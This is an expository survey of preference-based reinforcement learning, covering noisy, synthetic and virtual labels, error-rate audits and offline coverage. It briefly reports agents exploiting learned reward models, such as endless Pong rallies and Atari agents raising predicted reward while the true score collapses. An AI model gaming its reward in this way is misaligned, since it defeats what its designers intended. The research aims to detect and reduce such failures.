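# Reinforcement learning from noisy, synthetic and virtual preferences

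## How an agent learns from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent (a program that controls something, such as a robot or a game character) from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores everything the agent does, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings would capture the task only roughly, and the agent would maximise the formula whether or not the eggs came out right. A person who could not write the formula can still watch two short videos of the robot and pick the better one.

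The quality of the comparisons limits how good the agent can be. Some comparisons are mistaken, some come from another AI model, and some come from a fixed rule, without anyone watching a video.

### States, actions and returns

At each time step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. For a robot arm, the state might be the joint angles and the position of the object in front of it, and the action might be the torque to apply at each joint. The environment then moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for picking actions. It assigns a probability to every available action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory.

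A reward function r(s, a) gives a number for each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers:

G = r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of the rewards. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return. In the preference-based version, it never sees r and uses a substitute built from comparisons.

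People can compare single actions, single states or whole trajectories. The survey *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) points out that comparing actions is demanding because the judge needs to know how each action will turn out in the long run. Trajectories are easier to judge, but a preference between two of them doesn't show which steps led to it. The usual compromise is to compare short segments of a trajectory.

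### The training loop

Researchers had trained agents from human rankings before 2017, but on small problems. The closest predecessors of Christiano and colleagues handled continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom and assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features. The 2017 work used deep neural networks instead, on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari games. Its loop has three processes, which run at the same time:

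1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The person marks one clip as better, marks the two as equal, or declines to compare them.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, and the updated model goes back to the first process.

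Human answers are scarce, so the choice of pairs matters. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They describe this as a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

With 700 human labels per task, the simulated robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari were less consistent. With 5,500 human labels, the agents learned something on most games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The most persuasive result may be that a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, a task with no benchmark score, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

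Few later papers used people on this scale. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on human preferences replaces the human with a reward function because of cost. This substitute, called a scripted teacher, is a program that labels each pair using the ground-truth reward.

### From comparisons to a reward

The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let G(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over segment A. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers A to B as

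P(A ≻ B) = exp G(A) / (exp G(A) + exp G(B)) = σ(G(A) − G(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

*Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* (Zhang, Bao and Kashima, 2024) states the assumption behind the formula: the annotator perceives each segment's true score plus a random disturbance, and picks the segment with the larger total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the sigmoid in the formula. The model therefore already allows for inconsistent answers when the two scores are close, but for almost none when they are far apart.

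The formula uses only the difference between the segments' scores. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step does not change the predictions for segments of equal length, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the predicted rewards to zero mean and constant spread before training the policy on them.

To fit the reward model, write the label as two numbers: y = (1, 0) if the annotator preferred A, (0, 1) for B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for the pair is

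L = −[y_A log P(A ≻ B) + y_B log P(B ≻ A)],

and training adjusts the reward model to lower the total over all pairs. The same two equations were still in use in October 2026, when Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, built a method for carrying preferences from one robot task to another.

### One pair, two possible labels

Suppose the reward model currently scores segment A at 2 and segment B at 1, and A really is better. The predicted probability of preferring A is σ(1) = 0.73. The slope of the loss with respect to A's score is P(A ≻ B) − y_A, and for B's score it is the same number with the opposite sign. One training step of size 0.1, treating the two scores as free numbers, does the following:

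| Label | Loss | Slope for A's score | New score of A | New score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (A better) | −log 0.73 = 0.31 | −0.27 | 2.03 | 0.97 |
| Flipped (B better) | −log 0.27 = 1.31 | +0.73 | 1.93 | 1.07 |

The flipped label moves the scores of A and B closer together by 2.7 times as much as the correct label moves them apart. In practice, the reward model is a neural network that doesn't store a separate score for each segment, so each update also shifts the scores of every segment that resembles A or B.

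The imbalance grows as the model becomes more confident. With a gap of 5 between the scores, a correct label has a loss of 0.007, while a flipped one has a loss of 5.007 and a gradient about 148 times larger. Cross-entropy gives the most influence to the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability. This helps correct the model when it is wrong, but it also makes the model learn more from the annotator's mistakes.

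Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. The predicted probability of any answer then never falls below 0.05, so the loss on a single label never exceeds 3.0. In the example with a gap of 5, the pull of the flipped label drops from 0.99 to 0.11. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, however obvious the answer, whereas the error rate in the plain formula approaches zero as the gap grows.

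Wrong labels do more harm when they are concentrated on one kind of segment than when they are random. If many annotators judged the same pair and a random 10% of them chose wrongly, the loss would be lowest at a predicted probability of 0.9 for the better segment, which corresponds to a score gap of log 9, or about 2.2. These errors would limit the gap but leave the ranking correct. Errors that fall repeatedly on one kind of segment can outnumber the correct labels there and reverse the ranking.

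### Labelling during training or beforehand

In the online setting, annotators judge the agent's own behaviour while it learns. In the offline setting, they judge previously recorded trajectories and finish before training starts.

Online labelling costs more than the time spent judging suggests, because annotators must be available throughout training. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took 3 to 5 seconds per query, so 5,000 labels took roughly 5 hours, or about $36 of work at the US minimum wage. The computing for an Atari run cost about $25. But that run lasted about a day, and the 5 hours of labelling had to be spread across it. Zhang and colleagues describe online annotators as fully occupied during training and mostly waiting for trajectories. Training suffers when annotators do not keep to the schedule. One contractor's irregular hours made progress on the Hopper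 robot irregular.

Some of the waiting is avoidable. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents a labelling platform on which the agent and the reward model train asynchronously. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a queue that always held at least 1,000 requests, so that labellers did not run out of work. With a long queue, however, some answers concern a policy that has since changed.

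Offline labelling removes the waiting. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show a person stored segments and fit a reward model to the answers. They then use the model to assign a reward to every stored step, and train the policy on the stored data alone. The agent never acts in the environment, which matters when a real robot could break things. Many annotators can work in parallel, at any hour, and other researchers can reuse the labels. Yuan and colleagues collected crowdsourced feedback this way for 30 tasks, covering more than 15 million steps.

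Offline methods can also need very few comparisons. On a simple maze, Shin and colleagues nearly matched the performance of the true reward with 15 comparisons, 5 chosen at random and 10 by their algorithm, but 15 were not enough on a larger maze. *OPRIDE* (2026) reports that about 10 queries usually suffice for reasonable performance in offline settings. Comparing these figures with the thousands of labels used for Atari makes the offline approach look better than it is, because a small maze is a far easier task and the labels in the maze experiments came from a scripted teacher that made no mistakes.

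Offline labelling removes the chance to correct the reward model once the agent starts to exploit it. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their queries at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. This may have happened because those early queries showed only an untrained policy.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) took reward models from complete, successful training runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. With online labelling, annotators can mark such behaviour as bad soon after it appears. In language-model training, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*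 found online labelling important for summarisation but not for simpler changes of style.

Zhang and colleagues work in a mixed setting where all the human preferences are offline but the agent still explores the environment as it learns, so it can reach states that no annotator judged. In their Pusher task, a robot arm has to push a cylinder to a target. The stored states cluster tightly around those of arms that are already pushing, while an untrained arm moves through different states. A reward model fitted only to the offline preferences could not rank the untrained arm's behaviour correctly.

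### Copying behaviour and storing it

Behaviour cloning uses stored trajectories without any reward. It trains the policy to copy recorded actions by raising the probability of the action taken in each recorded state, typically by minimising −log π(a | s). Its errors compound, because a small slip takes the agent to a state that is missing from the recordings, where its next action is likely to be worse. A policy that copies perfectly also repeats every fault in the recorded behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues use cloning mainly to initialise the policy, so that the first clips annotators see contain something worth judging.

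A replay buffer stores the agent's own experience, and the training algorithm repeatedly draws random batches from it, so it can learn from the same step more than once. When the reward is learned, the reward of an old step changes whenever the reward model does. Ibarz and colleagues therefore store no rewards in the buffer and compute them with the current model. PEBBLE, a baseline in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), relabels the whole buffer after every update of the reward model. A buffer usually contains both the agent's poor early attempts and its later, better ones.

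### Noisy, synthetic and virtual preferences

The ideal label comes from an attentive person and agrees with the ground-truth reward. Real training data depart from this in three ways.

A noisy preference is a label that contradicts the ground-truth reward. For *RIME* (2024), five students with no background in robotics judged a simulated robot's attempts at backflips, and nearly 40% of their labels contradicted an expert's reward function. An error rate of this kind counts differences of aim as well as careless mistakes. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues' annotators penalised dying, which the game's score ignores. Christiano and colleagues told people to favour an upright posture when judging the four-legged Ant robot, and the resulting labels were more useful than the scripted teacher's.

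A synthetic preference is produced by an AI model or inferred from other labels. (Older papers, including the two Atari ones, use "synthetic" for a scripted teacher.) *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a model that compares images of a robot arm, and gives two reasons its labels may differ from the ground truth. A single fixed camera can hide the distance that determines the correct label. And when one image shows a better grip and the other shows an object nearer its goal, the label depends on which of the two the judge values more, whether the judge is a model or a person.

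A virtual preference comes from a rule that ranks an item of offline data above an item of the agent's own behaviour, without anyone looking at either. Ibarz and colleagues used an early form of this in 2018, pairing each clip from the agent's initial trajectories with a random clip from a human demonstration and labelling the demonstration as better. The 500 pairs prepared for the annotator thus yielded 1,000 more labels without further annotation. Zhang and colleagues apply such a rule throughout training, taking the agent's side of each comparison from the replay buffer. *SPLC* (2026), on robots that move through crowds, uses a different rule, which generates labels from fixed evaluation criteria instead of a segment's source.

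A label's source does not determine whether it is correct. If two images differ only in how close an object is to its goal, a vision-language model that picks the closer one has produced a correct synthetic label, while many of the students' labels were wrong despite coming from humans. A virtual preference can also go from correct to wrong during training. The rule that the recording is better is nearly always true while the agent performs badly, but it produces false labels once the agent outperforms the recordings. In Breakout, where the human demonstrators had never used the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall, the automatic labels of Ibarz and colleagues made the agent worse.

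## Measuring how often the preferences are wrong

Experimenters set the error rate of a scripted teacher, but they have to measure it for human annotators, which requires a test for what counts as an error. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives a simple one. The label y is 1 if the annotator preferred the first segment and −1 if they preferred the second. The label agrees with the reward if y has the same sign as the first segment's return minus the second's.

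Pairs with equal returns always fail this test. They are common in tasks where most steps give no reward, and counting them as errors would inflate the rate.

### Scripted teachers that make mistakes

Before B-Pref, most algorithms faced only perfect scripted teachers. Lee and colleagues replaced these with a short program that handles each pair of segments in a fixed order:

1. If both segments earn less than a threshold δ_skip, discard the pair.
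2. If their totals differ by less than δ_equal, record a tie.
3. Otherwise, draw the winner from the Bradley–Terry model, after multiplying both scores by a constant β. A reward earned t steps before the end of the segment counts γᵗ times as much as one earned at the end.
4. With probability ε, swap the label.

Each teacher in the benchmark changes one setting and leaves the others at their ideal values.

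| Teacher | Setting | Rule | Human failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞ | Always picks the larger total | None |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Picks by Bradley–Terry probability | Inconsistent answers on close calls |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Swaps 10% of labels, however large the gap | Accidental slips |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives later steps more weight | Remembering mainly the end of a clip |
| Skip | δ_skip > 0 | Discards pairs where both segments are poor | Declining to choose between two bad clips |
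| Equal | δ_equal > 0 | Records a tie for similar totals | Declining to choose between two similar clips |

The myopic teacher discounts early steps more heavily than γ = 0.9 might suggest. In the 50-step segments of the walking tasks, the first step counts 0.6% as much as the last, and the final seven steps carry just over half the weight. The teacher can therefore prefer a segment where the robot flounders and then recovers to one where it walks well and then stumbles. Its error rate depends on how often the end of a segment is unrepresentative of the rest.

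The skip and equal thresholds rise as the agent improves. Each is a tenth of the current policy's average return over a segment. If a 1,000-step episode earns 400, a 50-step segment earns about 20 and each threshold is 2. Once the agent earns 800 per episode, each threshold is 4.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, their updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and stoc teachers. Random errors in 10% of the labels were therefore enough to seriously impair learning. Softening every label from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.05) barely helped on the one task where they tried it. On the four-legged Quadruped robot, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle, so letting annotators decline to choose between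 two similar options may not hurt learning.

### Error rates in real labels

Ibarz and colleagues measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their human-labelled Atari experiments. Errors at that level had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

Other datasets look far worse. The students who labelled backflips for *RIME* contradicted the reward almost 40% of the time. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked human labels for Adroit, a simulated robot hand that has to turn a pen to a target orientation. In one dataset, 60% of the labels contradicted the ground-truth reward, and in the other 55% did, compared with the 50% expected from random labelling.

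They describe the human preference data as 100 pairs of 100-step segments. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval is about 50% to 70% for the first figure and 45% to 65% for the second, so neither is clearly different from chance. If the true error rate is above 50%, carelessness cannot be the whole explanation, because completely careless labels would be wrong only about half the time. A higher rate means that people were consistently judging something other than the reward, and reversing every label would make the set agree with the reward more often.

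The agents trained on these labels did surprisingly well. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on the first dataset and 89 on the second. A standard offline algorithm that Yuan and colleagues trained on the true reward scored 78 and 83 on the same datasets. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but it suggests either that many of the contradictions were not mistakes or that the recorded behaviour was good enough to make up for bad labels.

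Yang and colleagues attribute their limited results on Adroit to label noise. Their evidence is a separate test on four Quadruped tasks, where they corrupted a growing share of a scripted teacher's labels. With 20% of the labels corrupted, their method still beat every method they compared it with. Near 50%, its performance dropped and it lost most of its lead over DPPO, an earlier offline method. The test shows that this much noise would hurt performance, but not that the Adroit labels are that noisy. It was also milder than the percentages suggest, because the procedure changed some of the corrupted labels to ties instead of reversing them.

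Checking crowdsourced labels can make them much more accurate. Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. To test their procedure, they had experts label 300 segments of a driving task in which a car turns left across traffic. Five crowdworkers then labelled 100 trajectories each under three conditions: with only a task description, with five worked examples added, and with both the examples and a filter. The filter mixed in pairs that experts had already labelled and discarded work below an accuracy threshold. Each addition raised accuracy, and agreement with the experts reached 98%. That figure covers one task, and the filter selects for agreement with experts, so it is weak evidence of agreement with a reward function.

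Language-model projects usually report how often two people agree, which is a different quantity. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), labellers in one instruction-following project agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, even after screening. If each labeller errs independently at rate e, two of them agree with probability

A = (1 − e)² + e².

An agreement rate of 72.6% then corresponds to an error rate of about 16% per person. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites a typical disagreement rate of 25% and evidence that 10% label error harms control agents. Under the same assumption, 25% disagreement means about 15% error, which is above the harmful level by about 5 percentage points rather than 15.

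### When a contradiction is not an error

The test at the start of this section compares summed rewards, but people may not judge segments that way. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one two-step segment it moves towards the goal, and in another it moves away. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares the summed-reward model with one based on regret, which measures how much a segment reduces the return the agent could still have achieved. In an environment without randomness,

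regret = V*(start) − [G + V*(end)],

where G is the segment's summed reward and V* is the best return achievable from a state. Moving towards the goal gives −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and moving away gives −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives conditions under which the two models coincide: the environment has no randomness, and both segments begin in the same state and run to the end of an episode. Short clips from the middle of a task rarely meet them.

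*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence that labels computed from summed segment rewards do not match human judgments. Some of the "errors" found by checking a human dataset against such labels may therefore be correct answers. B-Pref's oracle also compares sums, so it too is an imperfect model of an ideal annotator.

The reward may also describe the task poorly. Yuan and colleagues' driving reward combined eight hand-designed factors. On the left-turn task, an agent trained on crowd labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for one trained on the reward and 52% for one trained on a scripted teacher's labels. On the other two driving tasks, the agent trained on the reward did better than the one trained on crowd labels. Each average comes from three training runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

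A third possibility is that annotators want different things, so their labels can differ without anyone making a mistake. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 users who judge robot movement by three qualities. For the Ant robot, these are stable posture, consistent direction and keeping to a target speed. Each user weights the qualities differently and calls a segment good if its weighted score exceeds 0.5. A segment might score 0.9 for posture, 0.2 for direction and 0.3 for speed. A user with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would give it 0.77 and call it good, but a user with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would give it 0.35 and call it bad.

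Kim and colleagues then added errors modelled on B-Pref's teachers, which changed 16% of the labels in one condition and 28% in another. Because the users are simulated, the experimenters know which disagreements come from different weights and which from errors. Their method sorts users into a few groups with similar preferences and trains one policy per group. With three or five groups, it generally satisfied users better than a single policy trained on everyone's labels, and the advantage largely persisted with the added errors. The method relies on differences between users that would be lost if all disagreement were treated as noise. The experiments did not test whether real users fall into such groups.

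### How to audit a set of labels

The following procedure takes a few hours of labelling and needs no special software.

1. Write down what "better" means for the task, and decide how to treat ties.
2. Draw at least 100 pairs at random from the labels that will be used for training. New random pairs could give a misleading rate, because many systems ask people about the pairs on which their reward models disagree, and those are often harder.
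3. Relabel the sample. In a simulator, use the ground-truth reward, preferably with both summed reward and regret. Elsewhere, ask an expert who cannot see the original labels.
4. Compute the error rate e with its 95% interval, e ± 1.96 √(e(1 − e)/n), where n is the number of pairs.
5. Send some pairs back to the same annotators after a few days, with their earlier answers hidden and the left and right clips swapped.
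6. Break the errors down by annotator, by the size of the reward gap and by type of segment.

If 30 of 100 labels contradict an expert's reference labels, the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate runs from 21% to 39%. With 120 contradictions in 400 pairs, it narrows to between 25.5% and 34.5%. The expert's own mistakes also raise the measured disagreement. If the expert errs independently at rate f and disagrees with the original labels at rate d, the annotators' error rate is (d − f)/(1 − 2f). With d = 30% and f = 5%, that is about 28%.

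The repeated queries help distinguish carelessness from disagreement about the goal. Annotators who often change their answers to the same query are adding noise, but those who consistently contradict the reward are probably applying a different standard. In that case, the remedy is to revise the instructions or the reward.

People often change their preferences when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though the 59% is based on only 29 comparisons, with an interval from 41% to 77%. The researchers then tested their models only on the clear preferences. Recording the strength of each preference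 takes one extra click and shows which labels to doubt first.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that repeating a question does not detect annotators who consistently misread it. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", for example, will pass every repeat test. The researchers recommend repeating items to find people with no real opinion, rewording items to find opinions formed on the spot, and comparing answers across several related questions to find different readings of the same word. In two language-model datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, so their inconsistencies had not averaged out.

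### How many more labels noise requires

Suppose each label is flipped independently with a known probability e, the same for every pair. Write labels as +1 and −1, and let m be the average that correct labels would have for some kind of comparison. The flips shrink that average to (1 − 2e)m. Dividing by 1 − 2e recovers m but also magnifies the random scatter by the same factor. Since scatter falls with the square root of the number of labels, restoring the original precision takes roughly

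1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many labels.

| Error rate | Labels needed, relative to no errors | Clean labels that 1,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 640 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 360 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 160 |
| 40% | 25 times | 40 |
| 45% | 100 times | 10 |

The number of labels needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50%, so the width of the audit's interval matters. An error rate between 21% and 39% means 3 to 21 times as many labels. Auditing 400 pairs narrows that range to about 4 to 10 times.

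Christiano and colleagues found that human labels in Atari often worked about as well as 40% fewer labels from a scripted teacher. According to the formula, flipping 11% of labels uniformly at random would produce that loss. That rate is close to the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues later measured. The match may be partly luck, since Christiano and colleagues suspected that inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling speed also contributed to the loss.

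Real errors are seldom uniform. If they fall mainly on near-ties, the same average error rate does less harm. Suppose half the pairs are near-ties with a 50% error rate and the other half have a 17.2% error rate. The average is 33.6%, at which the formula predicts a need for 9 times as many labels. A learner that can identify the near-ties can ignore them and needs fewer than 5 times as many. If most labels on some type of segment are wrong, more labels will not fix the ranking.

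In a September 2026 experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a language model with 70 billion parameters as the ground-truth reward and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences (*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, 2026). For the noisy set of labels, they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and scored the choices with the large model.

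With or without noise, the best achievable improvement grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99% of the variation without noise and 95% with it. The fit describes the curve's shape, not its height, so noise could still have reduced the improvement. But because growth is so slow, losing the same fraction of labels matters less in a large dataset. Cutting 300,000 labels to a ninth lowers √(log M) by about 9%, while cutting 600 labels to a ninth lowers it by about 19%.

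*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports similar tolerance. Randomly flipping labels had little effect on the accuracy of language reward models until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. The models became less confident but mostly kept the right ranking. This seems to conflict with B-Pref, which found damage at 10%. The difference may be partly due to dataset size and how success was measured. Accuracy on held-out pairs tests a reward model on familiar behaviour, but an agent trained on that model searches for new behaviour that scores highly.

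*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) shows that evaluating a learned reward on the data used to train it can be misleading. One experiment measured the distance from the ground truth of two rewards, one trained with labelling errors and one without, where lower is better. On the data used for reward learning, the reward trained with errors looked better, at 0.136 against 0.165. On the data from reinforcement learning, it looked worse, at 0.164 against 0.130.

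## Checking what the offline data can support

An offline agent never tries anything for itself, so it cannot learn about behaviour that nobody recorded, even if the experimenter collects many more comparisons and every label is perfect. Some datasets are so one-sided that an agent does well on them without learning anything from the preferences.

### How well the data cover the best policy

The density ratio measures coverage by dividing how often the best policy would take some action in some state by how often that combination occurs in the data. If a combination makes up 20% of the best policy's steps but 0.2% of the recorded ones, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.002 = 100. The learner then sees 20 examples of it in 10,000 recorded steps, compared with 2,000 if the best policy had collected the data. If the combination never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite.

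What matters for learning is how far this imbalance can hide errors. Both Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a concentrability coefficient for this. For a model of the dynamics, meaning how the environment moves from one state to the next, it is

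C_T = the maximum, over all candidate models, of (average error on the best policy's steps) / (root-mean-square error on the recorded steps).

With a coefficient of 10, a model's error can be ten times as large in the situations the best policy reaches as on the recordings.

The largest density ratio is an upper bound on this coefficient, often a loose one. If a model is right everywhere except on the rare combination above, where its error is 1, its average error along the best policy is 0.2 and its root-mean-square error on the data is √0.002, or about 0.045. The quotient is 4.5, far below the largest density ratio of 100. In real tasks, experimenters can rarely compute either the ratio or the coefficient, because they do not know the best policy.

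Recordings of a random policy can cover a task well but be of low quality, earning very little reward. This matters for virtual preferences, which are based on the assumption that the recordings are better than the agent's behavior.

### Why whole-trajectory comparisons are harder

If the data contain the right action half as often as the best policy takes it, the density ratio for that step is 2. Comparing whole trajectories means multiplying the ratios across all the steps, which gives 2³⁰, or about a billion, over 30 steps. Someone choosing each action by coin flip would produce the best trajectory about once in a billion attempts. Zhan and colleagues prove that a per-step ratio of C can become C to the power H over H steps.

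This is again an upper bound. Their coefficient for the reward is at most about 33,000 here, the square root of the trajectory ratio, and it reaches that value only if the reward could be any function of the whole trajectory. If the return is instead a sum of separate rewards for each step, and each choice in the data really was made by an independent coin flip, their definition gives a coefficient of √15, or about 3.9. Each step's contribution then appears in many different combinations, so the learner can separate it from the rest.

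Good per-step coverage may not be enough when the choices in the data are linked across steps. Suppose a task has two steps, each offering actions X and Y. Half the recorded trajectories take X and then Y, and the other half take Y and then X. Every action appears half the time at each step, so the per-step ratio never exceeds 2. If annotators find the two kinds of trajectory equally good, X could be better by one point at both steps, or Y could be. The best trajectory is X, X in the first case and Y, Y in the second, but no number of these comparisons can tell the two cases apart. A learner could do so almost immediately if the data included a reward for every step. Zhan and colleagues prove more generally that good per-step coverage does not guarantee that an agent can learn from trajectory comparisons, even when the true reward is a sum over steps.

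One way to avoid this problem is to ask annotators to compare single actions. Zhan and colleagues give a guarantee for such comparisons that requires only per-step coverage, provided the alternatives shown to annotators cover all the available actions and the best action is usually better by a clear margin. Using short segments also reduces the problem, because a per-step ratio of 2 multiplies to only 32 over 5 steps. People also find short segments easier to judge than single actions.

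With segments, the data need not contain a complete example of the desired behaviour. Shin and colleagues recorded a simulated agent moving between random points in an open space, and six people then taught it to circle the space anticlockwise, although no recording contained a full circuit. From 1,000 random trajectories of a cart with a pole attached, they trained a policy that kept the pole balanced and in view for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the data. In both cases, the recordings contained all the parts of the desired behaviour and were varied enough to recombine.

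### Planning for the worst plausible model

Where the data are thin, many reward models fit the preferences about equally well. An agent that trusts the best-fitting one will tend to seek out behaviour that this model happens to overrate. Pessimism guards against this by optimising against the worst model that is still consistent with the data:

π̂ = the policy with the highest value of min V(π; T, R),

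where V is the expected return and the minimum runs over all plausible dynamics models T and reward models R. Zhan and colleagues call a reward model plausible if its log-likelihood on the preferences falls within a set margin of the best achievable, and they treat dynamics models in the same way.

Suppose two reward models remain plausible. Policy A would earn 9 under the first and 3 under the second, while policy B would earn 6 and 5. A has the higher average, but a pessimistic learner picks B because its worst case is better. If further comparisons ruled out the second model, the learner would pick A.

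Preferences reveal only differences between returns, so Zhan and colleagues subtract the average return of a reference set of trajectories before taking the minimum. They recommend using the recorded trajectories as the reference set. If the dynamics are known and the true reward is among the plausible ones, the learned policy is at least as good as the behaviour in the reference set.

The minimisation is hard to compute in general. Pace and colleagues replace it with a penalty wherever several models disagree. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) instead trains the policy and a model as opponents in a game, which gives a guarantee without constructing the set of plausible models. Its algorithm performed about as well as the best existing methods on continuous control tasks.

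### Two sources of error

The guarantee for a pessimistic learner adds up two errors. In the version that Pace and colleagues prove, the gap between the best policy and the learned one is, with high probability, at most

H · R_max · C_T · √(c_T L_T / N_o) + 2 α κ · C_R · √(c_R L_R / N_p).

The left term comes from learning the dynamics and depends on the number of recorded steps N_o, the episode length H and the largest possible return R_max. The right term comes from learning the reward and shrinks as the number of comparisons N_p grows. C_T and C_R are the coefficients for dynamics and reward, c_T and c_R are constants, and L_T and L_R grow with the complexity of the models. The factor α is 1 if the experimenter picks pairs at random and may be smaller if they pick pairs on which the reward models disagree.

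The remaining factor, κ, is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the possible differences in return, where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. It is about 5 if returns lie between 0 and 1, and about 150 if they lie between 0 and 5. When two returns are far apart, annotators nearly always give the same answer, so their labels show which return is higher but give little information about the size of the gap.

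Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the reward error but leaves the dynamics error unchanged. For Sim-OPRL, the method Pace and colleagues propose, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε_T is the dynamics error. If ε is 20 points, reducing the dynamics error from 18 points to 10 cuts the required number by a factor of 25. Recording more behaviour can therefore help more than labelling more of it.

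The proof assumes that the true reward and dynamics are among the candidate models and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out annotators who systematically misjudge one kind of segment.

### Sim-OPRL: asking about simulated behaviour

Shin and colleagues' method, OPRL (offline preference-based reward learning), asks about pairs of stored segments. Many of those show behaviour that no good policy would produce, and learning exactly how bad it is wastes comparisons. Sim-OPRL simulates the behaviour of promising policies in a learned model of the environment and asks about that instead. The practical version works as follows:

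1. Train five dynamics models on different random resamples of the recordings. Their largest disagreement about a step measures the uncertainty u_T.
2. Train five reward models on the preferences collected so far.
3. For each reward model, train a policy inside the learned dynamics to maximise that model's reward minus λ_T u_T. Each of these policies could turn out to be the best one.
4. Simulate ten trajectories from each policy. Among pairs from different policies, choose the one on which the reward models disagree most.
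5. Ask for a preference on that pair, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. Train the final policy on the average reward, minus penalties for disagreement about both reward and dynamics.

The search for questions is optimistic about the reward, because a policy that looks good under only one reward model is worth asking about. It is pessimistic about the dynamics, because a label on a trajectory that could never happen is of little use. Choosing questions this way removes C_R from the reward error in the guarantee, but the guarantee still depends on the dynamics coefficient C_T.

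Pace and colleagues counted the comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. A scripted teacher supplied the labels, and the figures are averages over six runs. The online method in the last column uses comparisons of trajectories from the real environment.

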